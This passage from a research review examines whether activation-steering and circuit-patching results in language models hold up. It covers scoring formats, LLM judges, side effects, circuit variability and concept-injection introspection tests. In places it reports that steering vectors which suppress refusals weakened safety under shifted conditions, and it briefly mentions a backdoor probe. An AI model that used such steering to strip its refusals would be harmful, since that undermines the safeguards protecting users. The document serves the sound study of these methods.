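The refusal vectors had large effects in multiple choice but no reliable effect in free text. Sycophancy rose clearly in the 7B model's free text but not in multiple choice. The free-text tests used coefficients twice as large, which may have contributed to the sycophancy result but makes the lack of a reliable refusal effect more striking. One of the three judges recorded no change on any refusal question, so scores on those questions may have had little room to change. Still, Raj's positive refusal steering did not increase refusals in free text either.

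One reason for the disagreement is that a multiple-choice question offers the refusal as an option, whereas in free text the model has to start refusing by itself. If steering raises the probability of a refusal from 1% to 20%, the log odds rise by 3.2, about as much as in the refusal rows of the multiple-choice column. But a model that always writes the most probable next word would still answer the question.

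Some conclusions hold in both multiple choice and free text. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compared several ways of building a vector, and the mean difference did best on most datasets in both formats. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) steered five behaviours in three models to test a measure of how well the positive and negative examples separate along the steering vector (the gap between their averages divided by their spread). The best of the three layers that scored highest on this measure achieved a median of 97% of the best possible gain in multiple choice, and 90–100% in free text with vectors built from free-text answers.

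They also tried to predict whether steering would work on individual questions from an activation's position along the steering vector. This worked in multiple choice, provided the examples separated well, but in free text the predictions were inconsistent across behaviours and models. Multiple choice may therefore be good enough for comparing methods, but it is a poor predictor of whether a particular model will show a particular behaviour.

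### Judges that disagree with people

Scoring free text requires a judge, usually another language model, and the judge's ratings may also reflect something other than the intended behaviour. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) used a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model to rate steered answers on 67 behaviours. A second judge from the Qwen family gave very similar ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A human also rated 20 answers for each of 15 important behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. Only four behaviours reached the team's required rank correlation of 0.70 between human and judge: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for novices and the use of analogies. The lowest correlation was 0.30.

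With only 20 answers, a judge whose true correlation is 0.8 would miss the target about one time in six, but chance can't explain 11 failures out of 15. The human check was weak because the rater was one of the researchers and started from ratings that a language model had drafted. The 0.93 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it pools many behaviours, and two judges can get a high correlation just by agreeing that some behaviours are common and others rare. Two language models may also make the same mistakes.

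Agreement between the judge and human raters varies by trait, even within one experiment. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), thirty people rated steered text, and the judge's scores had a correlation with their average rating of 0.80 for brevity but 0.44 for informality. The raters also agreed with one another least about informality, so the trait may be hard to rate. Across the steering range, the average human score rose from 2.23 to 3.77 and the judge's from 1.63 to 3.39. The judge's scores were too low throughout, but they gave roughly the right size for the change, which is what a steering experiment needs to measure.

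The choice of scorer can change the measured refusal rate considerably, even though refusal should be relatively easy to recognise. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 248 of 250 answers. But *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports that a judge model found refusals in 46.3% of 28,400 answers to harmless requests, while a rule that searched for phrases such as "I cannot help" found them in 34.4%. A vector that changes how a model phrases its refusals could lower the rate found by phrase matching without making the model any more helpful.

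A useful human check of the judge covers both steered and ordinary answers, tests each behaviour separately and hides which answers were steered. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) did much of this with 320 pairs of steered and unsteered outputs. The researchers randomised the order within each pair and whether they asked reviewers which output showed the target concept or its opposite. Agreement between the judge and the majority of reviewers was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *MetaSteer* (2026) relied on 50 outputs and one annotator, too few to show which behaviours the judge gets wrong.

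The judges in the CAA comparison did well on a stricter test. Two people rated 180 answers without knowing the model or the coefficient, and a third settled the large disagreements. The judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with the final human scores. The steering effects calculated from the two sets of scores, which matter more here, had the same sign in 10 of 12 cases. The judges are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement between multiple-choice and free-text results.

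### Side effects and shifted conditions

A score for the target behaviour also can't show what else the vector changed. Braun and colleagues found little spillover between the four properties they steered. Ong and colleagues looked at many more, and found that steering changed other behaviours in 33–50% of the pairs they tested, even with coefficients low enough to avoid visibly broken text. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a 1–4 scale. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No measure of similarity between the two vectors could predict this difference, because the similarity is the same whichever vector is used for steering.

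About 64% of the variation in these effects followed a single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse. A vector could raise the score for giving examples, for instance, just by making the model write more. Ong and colleagues found that length accounted for at most 19% of the effects, and that the pattern was much weaker in unsteered text. That is evidence against a simple bias in the judge, though a judge that rewards elaborate answers on many scales at once could still have inflated the pattern.

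Benchmarks combine the benefit and the damage in different ways. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringControl*, divide the gain by the room for improvement:

effectiveness = (steered − unsteered) / (1 − unsteered).

The score divides the rise by the largest rise possible, so a rise from 0.95 to 0.98 scores 0.6, twice as much as a rise from 0.30 to 0.51. Patching scores have the same problem when the denominator is small. Changes in untargeted behaviours, such as sycophancy and moral judgement, are reported as a separate figure.

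Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods in two Gemma models on 15 measures. One of their summary scores combines three ratings from 0 to 2, for the concept C, relevance to the instruction I and fluency F:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

The score is zero if any rating is zero, so a fluent answer full of the concept scores zero if it ignores the instruction. Across the wider set of measures, no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a purpose-written prompt without also causing more side effects. In languages other than English, the target effect often persisted, but relevance and fluency fell further than in English.

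Ordinary held-out questions resemble the questions used to build the vector, so they can miss such failures. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The effect kept its direction in 14 of 16 cases. Among the nine cases with a reliable effect on the original topic, the median vector kept only 46.5% of that effect on the new topic.

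Closely related behaviours also need testing. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé studied vectors that stop models from refusing harmless requests. They distinguish three kinds of specificity: preserving general abilities, preserving related behaviours, and preserving those related behaviours under shifted conditions. In four models with up to 8 billion parameters, steering reduced the unnecessary refusals. On the standard checks, it mostly preserved fluency, benchmark scores and the refusal of harmful requests. But under shifted conditions, safety fell with all five methods in every model, even when the researchers had built the vectors to preserve it.

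### Matching the score to the claim

The practical rule is to vary whatever should not matter if the claim is true, and to measure the claimed behaviour as people will encounter it. The NormBank study ends with a short table along these lines, and the other results add to it.

| Claim about the vector | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It raises this score | The same test on new questions, with control directions |
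| It changes the judgement behind the answer | The frozen vector with other letters, other line orders and answers in words |
| It improves the judgement | Matched cases that should receive different answers |
| It changes what the model writes | Free text, with a judge checked against people on steered answers for that behaviour |
| It changes little else | Unrelated abilities and closely related behaviours, on familiar and shifted prompts |

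A claim further down the table does not always depend on every row above it. Someone who wants a less sycophantic chatbot can skip the tests on answer letters and measure free text and side effects. Those tests are necessary for a claim that a vector represents social norms, and researchers should change which letter labels which answer before paying for judges. This takes only a few more runs on the same questions, with no new vector or human ratings.

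## Whether results repeat across prompts, models and methods

A sound score can still mislead if a study reports only its average. Suppose steering raises the logit difference by 2 on 60 questions and lowers it by 1 on 40 others. The average effect is +0.8, even though steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 40% of the questions.

If the effects on individual questions follow a bell curve, the share that moves the wrong way is

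Φ(−m/s),

where m is the average effect, s is the standard deviation of the effects, and Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a value. When the average is 0.43 standard deviations, a third of the questions move the wrong way. With 500 questions, the standard error of that average is only 0.045 standard deviations, so the effect would still be overwhelmingly significant.

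### Questions that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested whether contrastive activation addition (CAA) works consistently across the questions in 40 multiple-choice datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they measured the logit difference at seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope shows how well steering works. On several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, meaning that steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Some datasets had one cluster of positive slopes and another of negative ones, so the average slope described neither cluster.

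The team built the vectors from examples balanced between the answer letters and between "Yes" and "No", but steering still generally worked better when the target answer was "Yes", and on some datasets it worked much better towards one letter than the other. These factors explained much of the variation on some datasets and little on others.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the prompts used to build a steering vector explained its unreliability. (Braun also led the study of steered summaries.) The experiments used 36 of these datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat, and each vector was built from 250 examples and tested on 500. They compared seven types of prompt pair, in which the two prompts differed in the prefilled answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or any combination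 of these.

All seven types moved the average in the intended direction, and none was clearly best. About a third of the test questions moved the wrong way, though the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. For comparison, a vector whose effects were symmetric around zero would move half of them the wrong way.

Vectors built from the same questions with different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because with 200 to 500 examples, repeated samples of one prompt type gave vectors with cosine similarities above 0.99. Varying only the sample would therefore make the direction look almost perfectly determined, even though another reasonable prompt format could produce a very different one.

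### Agreement among the paired differences

The best predictor of reliability in this study was how well the individual activation differences agree with the steering vector:

agreement = (1/N) Σ cos(dᵢ, v),

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i and v is the mean of all N differences. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

Part of the link between agreement and effect size may come from the length of the steering vectors. Braun and colleagues mostly used a coefficient of 1 without rescaling the vectors, and scattered differences have a shorter mean, so datasets with scattered differences were probably steered less strongly. For example, if two differences of length 1 point 20 degrees apart, their mean lies 10 degrees from each, so the agreement is 0.98, and the mean is also 0.98 long. If they point 160 degrees apart, both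 figures are 0.17. The share of questions steered the wrong way is better evidence, because shortening a vector shrinks its effects without reversing them, at least at moderate strengths.

Agreement also depends on how the researcher pairs the examples. Braun points out in the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that matching each positive example with a different negative one changes the agreement but not the steering vector. Comparisons between datasets therefore need the same kind of pairing.

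The thesis concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. This fits the data, but the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions in one model. A related predictor, how well the positive and negative activations separate along the vector, also worked in Braun's experiments but had practically no correlation with success in Bas and Novak's free-text tests.

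Agreement is nearly the same quantity as the one that makes sign-flipped vectors resemble the original, so sign-flipped controls are hardest to outperform on the datasets where steering is most reliable.

### New wordings and new models

A steering vector also has to work on prompts unlike those that produced it. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding instructions to the system prompt or the user's message to encourage or discourage the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem in practice because people usually steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do.

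Simple rewording seems to matter less. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested mean-difference vectors on 12 word tasks, such as forming plurals and naming capitals, with eight wordings of each. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on plurals was 0.85 with the original wording and 0.89 with the others. On English-to-Spanish translation, it fell from 0.83 to 0.66.

The cosine between the vectors for two wordings barely predicted transfer. After accounting for the task, cosine explained at most a further 1.1% of the variance. A preliminary study of three tasks had found a correlation of −0.57 between cosine and transfer, but with 12 tasks the correlation was between −0.20 and 0.13, depending on the model. The earlier correlation came from pooling one task where steering worked with two where it didn't.

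The broadest test across models is Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, which covered up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It did not include CAA but examined three other methods:

- DoLa favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one, with the aim of making answers more factual.
- Function vectors add up the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with worked examples, and add the result to the residual stream.
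- Task vectors replace the residual stream at one layer with its value from a prompt with worked examples.

The original DoLa study reported results only for the first Llama family. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models and chose the best settings for each. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.32 in Llama 7B and from 0.23 to 0.26 in Pythia 6.9B. It did not change in five models, including both Llama 3 models, and fell in the other three. The largest fall was in Qwen 2 72B, from 0.44 to 0.39.

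The team tested function and task vectors on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. The table shows the share of model–task combinations in which steering with no worked examples reached a given fraction of the model's accuracy with five examples.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
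| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The search for the best function-vector settings was generous. In a 32-layer model, the team tried 2,048 settings (eight head counts, eight strengths and 32 layers) and kept the highest score on 50 word pairs. Chance must have helped some cases reach half of the five-example accuracy. The generous search makes the failures more convincing, since in 24% of cases no setting reached that level.

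### Does a failed transfer reveal an artefact?

DoLa's original scoring added up unnormalised values over the tokens of each answer, which can favour an answer because of its length. With this scoring, Llama 7B appeared to improve from 0.41 to 0.64 on one TruthfulQA metric. With the scoring corrected, it improved only to 0.52, so about half of the gain was a measurement artefact. The remaining gain did not appear in most of the other models.

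That remaining gain is not an artefact if the claim is that DoLa helps Llama 7B. DoLa's failures elsewhere are evidence against the general explanation that factual knowledge builds up gradually across layers. In four models, including Llama 7B, the team found that right and wrong answers both stayed improbable until the same layer and then rose together. Because DoLa helps Llama 7B even though it shows this pattern, the pattern alone can't explain where the method works.

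A failed transfer can also result from poor settings in the new experiment. With function vectors, 20% of cases reached 90% under default settings, and 52% did after a search for better ones, so many of the default failures came from a poor strength, layer or number of heads. If someone copies a layer number and a raw coefficient into another model and finds no effect, the result is very weak evidence about that model.

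Steering may also fail on a new model because that model is bad at the task. In Nadaf's experiments, accuracy without steering or worked examples correlated with steering success at 0.73 to 0.87. When steered to name the category a word belongs to ("animal" for "dog"), the base version of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.90, but the base Llama scored only 0.09. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues partly allowed for this by dividing steering results by each model's accuracy with five examples. They found no feature of the models' architecture that explained the remaining differences.

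To find out whether the original effect was an artefact, a researcher has to retest the original model with new questions, a corrected score and control directions. Testing other models shows how widely the effect holds.

### Circuits that change with the sample

Circuits found by patching vary too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) used edge attribution patching and its variants to search repeatedly for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and completing a range of years. They compared circuits by overlap, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 connections with 10 in common have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33.

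| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from one dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The first row comes from 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random with replacement from the dataset's prompts, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. Méloux and colleagues suggest that circuits are more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise. This is hard to accept from the table, because a new dataset has its own sampling noise and should change a circuit at least as much as a bootstrap sample of similar size. The paraphrasing row also omits subject–verb agreement. Differences in the set-up may explain part of the gap.

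Results vary even between individual prompts. When the team measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With faster gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over more prompts reduces the error. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error after 100 prompts is only 10% of the mean. But a circuit search uses a cut-off to keep or reject each connection, so even a small error can change the result for a borderline one.

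The choice of method can change a circuit almost completely. In the instruction-tuned Llama, two circuits for completing a range of years had 28 and 10 connections and shared only three. They were almost equally faithful, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. The lowest overlap, 0.071, was on the indirect object task, where circuits of nine and six connections shared one. That case is less informative because every circuit for the task disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

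### Different circuits, same computation?

Two circuits that share few connections may still perform the same function. Makou and colleagues tested this with 75 circuits from Pythia models by varying how common the words in the prompt were. In every condition, the model saw a sequence of words followed by a repetition of its beginning, and had to copy the next word. The team searched for circuits in four word-frequency bands and a mixed condition, using three independent samples of each.

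Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three samples from the same band, so most of the variation had nothing to do with frequency. Without comparing samples within a band, a researcher could report the small difference between bands as evidence that the model has separate circuits for rare and common words.

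To see whether the differences mattered, the team took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. They then compared the gain in accuracy on that condition with the average gain on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on its own condition.

A value of 1 means the connections help every condition equally. Measured values ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. Connections that looked specific to rare words were nearly as useful for common ones.

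However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while circuits found with more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being slightly larger. The asymmetry mostly reversed when they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement.

A positive control supports their main conclusion. The team trained ten small transformers, differing only in random seed, to copy a word from the prompt or recall one from memory, depending on a cue. Seven learned both rules, and in six of those, separate tests confirmed that the rules relied on different components. In these six models, the circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and transfer efficiency was about zero (−0.06). The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they exist,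 at least in small models built to have them.

### When steering, readout and patching disagree

Agreement between methods would be stronger evidence than repeating one method, provided that the methods can fail independently. Nadaf compared three methods, including steering and the logit lens, on the same 12 tasks in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an intermediate activation to see which tokens it already favours. Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. The logit lens counted as successful if, at some layer, the right token was among the top ten in more than 10% of cases.

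| | Logit lens succeeds | Logit lens fails |
|---|---|---|
| Steering succeeds | 58 | 10 |
| Steering fails | 3 | 1 |

Nadaf focuses on the ten cases where steering worked but the logit lens found nothing. For the base Llama on capital cities, steering reached an accuracy of 0.88, while the logit lens never exceeded 0.06. He concludes that the vectors carry instructions for a computation, not the answer itself. That may be right, and it would fit his finding that the output matrix maps most vectors to meaningless tokens.

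But the comparison is uneven, because he applied the logit lens to runs without steering. After the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction, so a failure there means only that the unsteered model doesn't rank the answer among its top ten next tokens. A successful steering vector is supposed to change that ranking.

Nadaf also applied the logit lens to steered runs. On the task of naming a word's first letter, it still recovered the answer in at most 3.5% of cases at any layer of the base Llama, though steering accuracy averaged 36%. The difference in scoring probably explains much of this gap. Nadaf counted steering as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in a short continuation, and a single letter can easily appear inside an unrelated word, whereas the logit lens was correct only if it gave the letter as the next token.

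Patching and steering results disagree in other places too. Translation into Spanish had a steering accuracy of about 0.90 in both Gemma models, but patching recovered nothing at any layer. Nadaf patched between two steered runs, one using a vector from the right wording and the other a vector from a different wording. This tests the difference between the two vectors, so it can't independently confirm that steering uses the model's normal mechanism. If both vectors work well, there may be little to recover. Zero recovery at every layer is also a reason to check the code, since replacing the last token's activation after the final layer should reproduce the other run's next token.

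Even the 58 agreements are weaker evidence than they seem, because the 10% thresholds are low and a model that is good at a task will tend to pass both tests regardless of how the methods are related.

When methods disagree, the researcher should first give them the same prompts, token positions and score. If the disagreement remains, it limits the claim:

- Steering works, but patching in the natural activation does not. The vector controls the behaviour but may not reflect how the model normally produces it, as with Shih and colleagues' translation vector.
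- A readout works, but steering does not. Later layers may not use the information in that form, as with the backdoor probe.
- Patching works, but steering does not. The activation matters, but one fixed vector may be a poor summary of what differs between prompts.

### What a robustness report should contain

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "significant" brain activity, because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper distinguishes estimation errors, which more data can reduce, from cases where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. More prompts would not decide between two equally faithful circuits, so the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

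For steering and patching, a useful report covers at least these sources of variation:

| Source | What to vary | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Test examples | Questions, grouped by template | The distribution of effects and the share that moves the wrong way |
| Construction examples | Several independent samples | The spread in effects, and in the vectors or circuits |
| Prompt format | Wordings, filled-in answers, instructions | Results for each format, including transfer between them |
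| Settings | Layer, relative strength, replacement value, score | The whole grid, with the main setting marked |
| Model | At least one other family, tuned separately | Results beside the model's unsteered ability |

Testing three layers, three strengths, three wordings and five samples makes 135 combinations, which is practical for a multiple-choice test. Finding circuits takes more compute. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU hours for their 75 circuits, or roughly ten hours each. They recommend running at least three searches, and five for models with a billion parameters or more, then keeping the connections that most searches find. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Their own average was well below that, at 0.56.

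Pooling results from several models into one correlation can create an artefact. Across five Pythia models, circuit size correlated at 0.96 with the share of a circuit's connections common to every condition, but the average correlation within individual models was 0.01. The pooled correlation reflected differences between the models, so researchers should report results for each model separately.

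Researchers should fix the main setting, score, exclusion rule and success threshold before seeing the test results. Written predictions are also informative when they fail, because without them it would be easy to present an unexpected result as expected. Nadaf predicted a steering accuracy of 0.35 to 0.55 for past tenses and almost zero for capitalising words, but the actual figures were 0.82 to 0.98 for past tenses, and 0.41 to 0.87 for capitalising in the Llama and Gemma models.

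*The Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. Researchers can search hundreds of settings for an interesting effect if they report the search and test the chosen setting on new data. But repeating an experiment will not reveal an error that every run shares, such as an answer letter built into a steering vector.

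## Do models notice injected concepts? A test case for controls

Some researchers use steering to test whether a language model can report on its own internal states. They add the vector for a concept such as "bread" to the model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. A correct report might be evidence of introspection, but steering could also make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, or lenient scoring could make the report look correct. More than a year after the first results, researchers still disagree about how much of the evidence remains under proper controls.

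### The original experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025, Lindsey (2026) tested nine of the company's Claude models. For each of 50 randomly chosen words, Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about {word}", then subtracted the average for other words to get the word's vector. In the test, Lindsey told the model that thoughts might be injected into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On injection trials, a hook added the word's vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer.

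Another language model judged the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, confirmed an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. None of the production models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without injection.

With 50 concepts, the 95% interval around that 20% runs from about 11% to 33%, and zero false alarms in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Picking the best setting probably inflated the success rate a little, but it can't have created the whole effect, because a model that guessed would hardly ever name a randomly chosen word.

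Success peaked at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, with injection strengths of 2 and 4 working about equally well. At low strengths, the model usually denied any injection. At high strengths, the concept dominated the response, so that injecting "vegetables" produced the answer "fruits and vegetables are good for me". In later layers, the model sometimes denied an injection, wrote the injected word in the middle of a sentence, and only then reported the injection.

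These strengths don't transfer to other studies, because the units differ. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the concept vector has length one, so a strength of 4 adds a vector of length 4. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), a strength of 4 adds a vector four times the median activation length at that layer, enough to rotate a perpendicular activation of median length by 76 degrees. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also mostly uses a strength of 4, but multiplies raw vectors with an average length of 4,664 and a standard deviation of 982, so some concepts are injected considerably more strongly than others. If Lindsey's raw vectors varied as much, this could partly explain why Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

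### A push towards "yes"

An injection might make "yes" more likely regardless of the question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". The share of "yes" answers did not rise.

This control rules out a push strong enough to flip any answer, but it could miss a weaker one. Suppose that injection raises the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.5 on every question. If the difference starts at −5 on the introspection question, injection raises the probability of "yes" from 0.7% to 18%. At 0.7%, there is still about an even chance of seeing no false alarms in 100 trials without injection. On an unrelated question that starts at −10, injection raises the probability to only 0.15%. A fair control question therefore needs roughly the same starting odds as the introspection question.

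One of Lindsey's other prompts gives some reason to worry about this. When asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes 20% of the time without injection and 42% of the time with it. But just 2 of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept.

A push towards answering "yes" can't explain a model correctly reporting *where* an injection took place. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adds a concept vector at one of ten candidate tokens and asks the model for that token's position. All three models tested beat the 10% expected from guessing, even with the position labels shuffled. Accuracy was low when the concept's word was written into the text at that position with no injection, so the models were not just picking out the odd word.

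### The injected word leaks into the answer

A concept vector makes the model more likely to write about the concept, so the model may claim to detect a thought because that gives it an opening to use the word. Lindsey tested this by changing the last line of the prompt to let the model talk about any concept it chose if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could now mention the injected word without claiming to detect it, but still reported the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

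A combination of two effects is harder to rule out. The disturbance from the injection might push the model to answer "yes", and the vector, still active while the model writes, might then lead it to name the concept. Such an answer would meet all four of Lindsey's criteria, because the model would say "yes" before naming the concept.

The remedy is to remove the vector before the answer begins. *Latent Introspection* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model. The model's written answers nearly always denied the injection, though its intermediate layers showed signs of detection. With accurate background information in the prompt, the share of injections it reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points. Direct steering of the answer can't explain this, because the vector was no longer being added. However, the prompt's stored keys and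 values still carry traces of the vector. A model needs such traces to report on an earlier state, but they could also leak the concept into the answer, probably less strongly than an active hook would.

Leakage is also a poor explanation for the results of two further experiments by Lindsey. In one, he injected the vector for an unrelated word while the model read a sentence. All the models could name the injected word at rates substantially above chance and could still copy out the sentence, so the injection hadn't replaced the text they were reading.

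In the other, he inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's own earlier answer. The model's reply normally described the word as an accident, but when he had also injected the "bread" vector before that point, the reply described it as intended. The word appeared in both versions, so the vector leaking "bread" into the output would not be enough to change the reply. A simpler explanation than introspection is still possible, because "bread" was already represented in the context and the word may just have been less out of place there.

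### A disturbance without its content

A model might detect that something is wrong without being able to tell what it is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness*, random vectors led the model to report an injection in 9 of 100 trials, but only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8. Reversed concept vectors at strength 4 worked about as well as the originals. Nobody knows what a reversed vector stands for, and the words the model named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made up these words, although it may have genuinely detected the injection.

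The reversed vectors make the comparison with random ones less convincing. Reversed vectors lie along lines that later layers evidently respond to, while random vectors mostly don't. Concept vectors may therefore outperform random ones because the model is more sensitive to their directions, regardless of their meaning.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts, in 61,575 trials on a Qwen model and 26,272 on a Llama model. The models could detect an anomaly but could not reliably name the injected concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common words such as "apple". "Apple" looks like a default guess, because it was also among the most common false alarms in a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals, when Lindsey had injected nothing.

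The detection rates in this replication exclude garbled, off-topic and hallucinated answers. If 60 of 100 answers are unusable and 20 of the remaining 40 report an injection, this method gives a detection rate of 50%. Lindsey's method counts incoherent answers as failures and would give at most 20%, so the two kinds of rate are not comparable. Excluding unusable answers is reasonable for testing whether a functioning model can detect an injection, but it makes strong injections look more detectable.

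Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. The model must not be able to pass using cues in the input alone, and passing must require it to represent something about its own state, beyond the representations it uses for the task. They found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from manipulation of their input. A general anomaly detector would behave this way, since it would respond to both odd sentences and odd activations.

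*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides the most detailed evidence on the other side. It tested 500 concepts, mostly in Google's Gemma 3 27B, and found moderate detection rates with no false alarms across varied prompts. Detection depended on many MLP features working together, not on a single direction that happened to favour "yes". However, the paper describes the result as "nontrivial internal anomaly detection", so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest, and partly disagree about whether detecting an internal anomaly counts as introspection. According to Macar, one of its first authors, Lindsey advised on the study, so it is not a fully independent replication.

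### Trained denials and the chat template

Developers train chat models to make certain statements about themselves, and this training could hide a real ability or create the appearance of one. Base models, which lack this training, gave many false alarms in Lindsey's experiment, and none did better than chance. *Mechanisms* likewise found that detection emerges after pretraining. It also found that removing the directions associated with refusal improved detection by about 50%, and adding a trained vector improved it by about 75%.

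A change in how readily a model reports is not the same as a change in what it can detect. A standard way to separate them is to suppose that every trial gives the model some amount of evidence, which varies with a standard deviation of 1 and is higher by d on injection trials. The model reports an injection when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Assume that false alarms in *Latent Introspection* started near zero, so the informative prompt brought them to about 0.6%. The threshold was then 2.51 above the average clean trial. A hit rate of 39.9% puts it 0.26 above the average injection trial, so

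d = 2.51 − 0.26 = 2.25.

If d stayed the same and the threshold rose until the hit rate was 0.3%, there would be only about three false alarms in ten million trials. The figures are therefore consistent with a model that could detect injections equally well under both prompts but reported them more readily under one. We can't tell from these figures whether the model's reports were based on evidence about its own state or about any anomaly.

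Training models to deny feelings also makes negative results hard to interpret. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) concludes that language models do not report injected pain states. Its prompts told the models that researchers might have altered their activations and gave them five possible descriptions in shuffled order. The models may have detected nothing, or they may have detected the injected state but not reported it because of this training.

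The prompt format can change these denials even without injection. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight chat models about themselves with and without the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. With the template, 53% of answers contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI", and 1% described feelings or experiences. Without it, the figures were 36% and 15%. Researchers who compare models in different formats could mistake this effect for a difference in introspection.

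Maczan also built a mean-difference vector for disclaimers in three models and compared it with a random direction of the same length. The table shows the share of answers that included a disclaimer when the template was present.

| Model | Unsteered | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40% | 70% | 30% | 25 points lower |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 70% | 25% | Little effect |
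| Gemma 2 9B | 75% | 90% | 65% | Little effect |

In Qwen, the random direction removed more disclaimers than subtracting the disclaimer vector did. Maczan argues that Qwen isn't simply reacting to any large vector, because the two vectors had the same length. But equal length only rules out a difference in length as the reason the random vector had more effect. Many vectors of this length may well remove Qwen's disclaimers, and testing more random directions would show whether they do.

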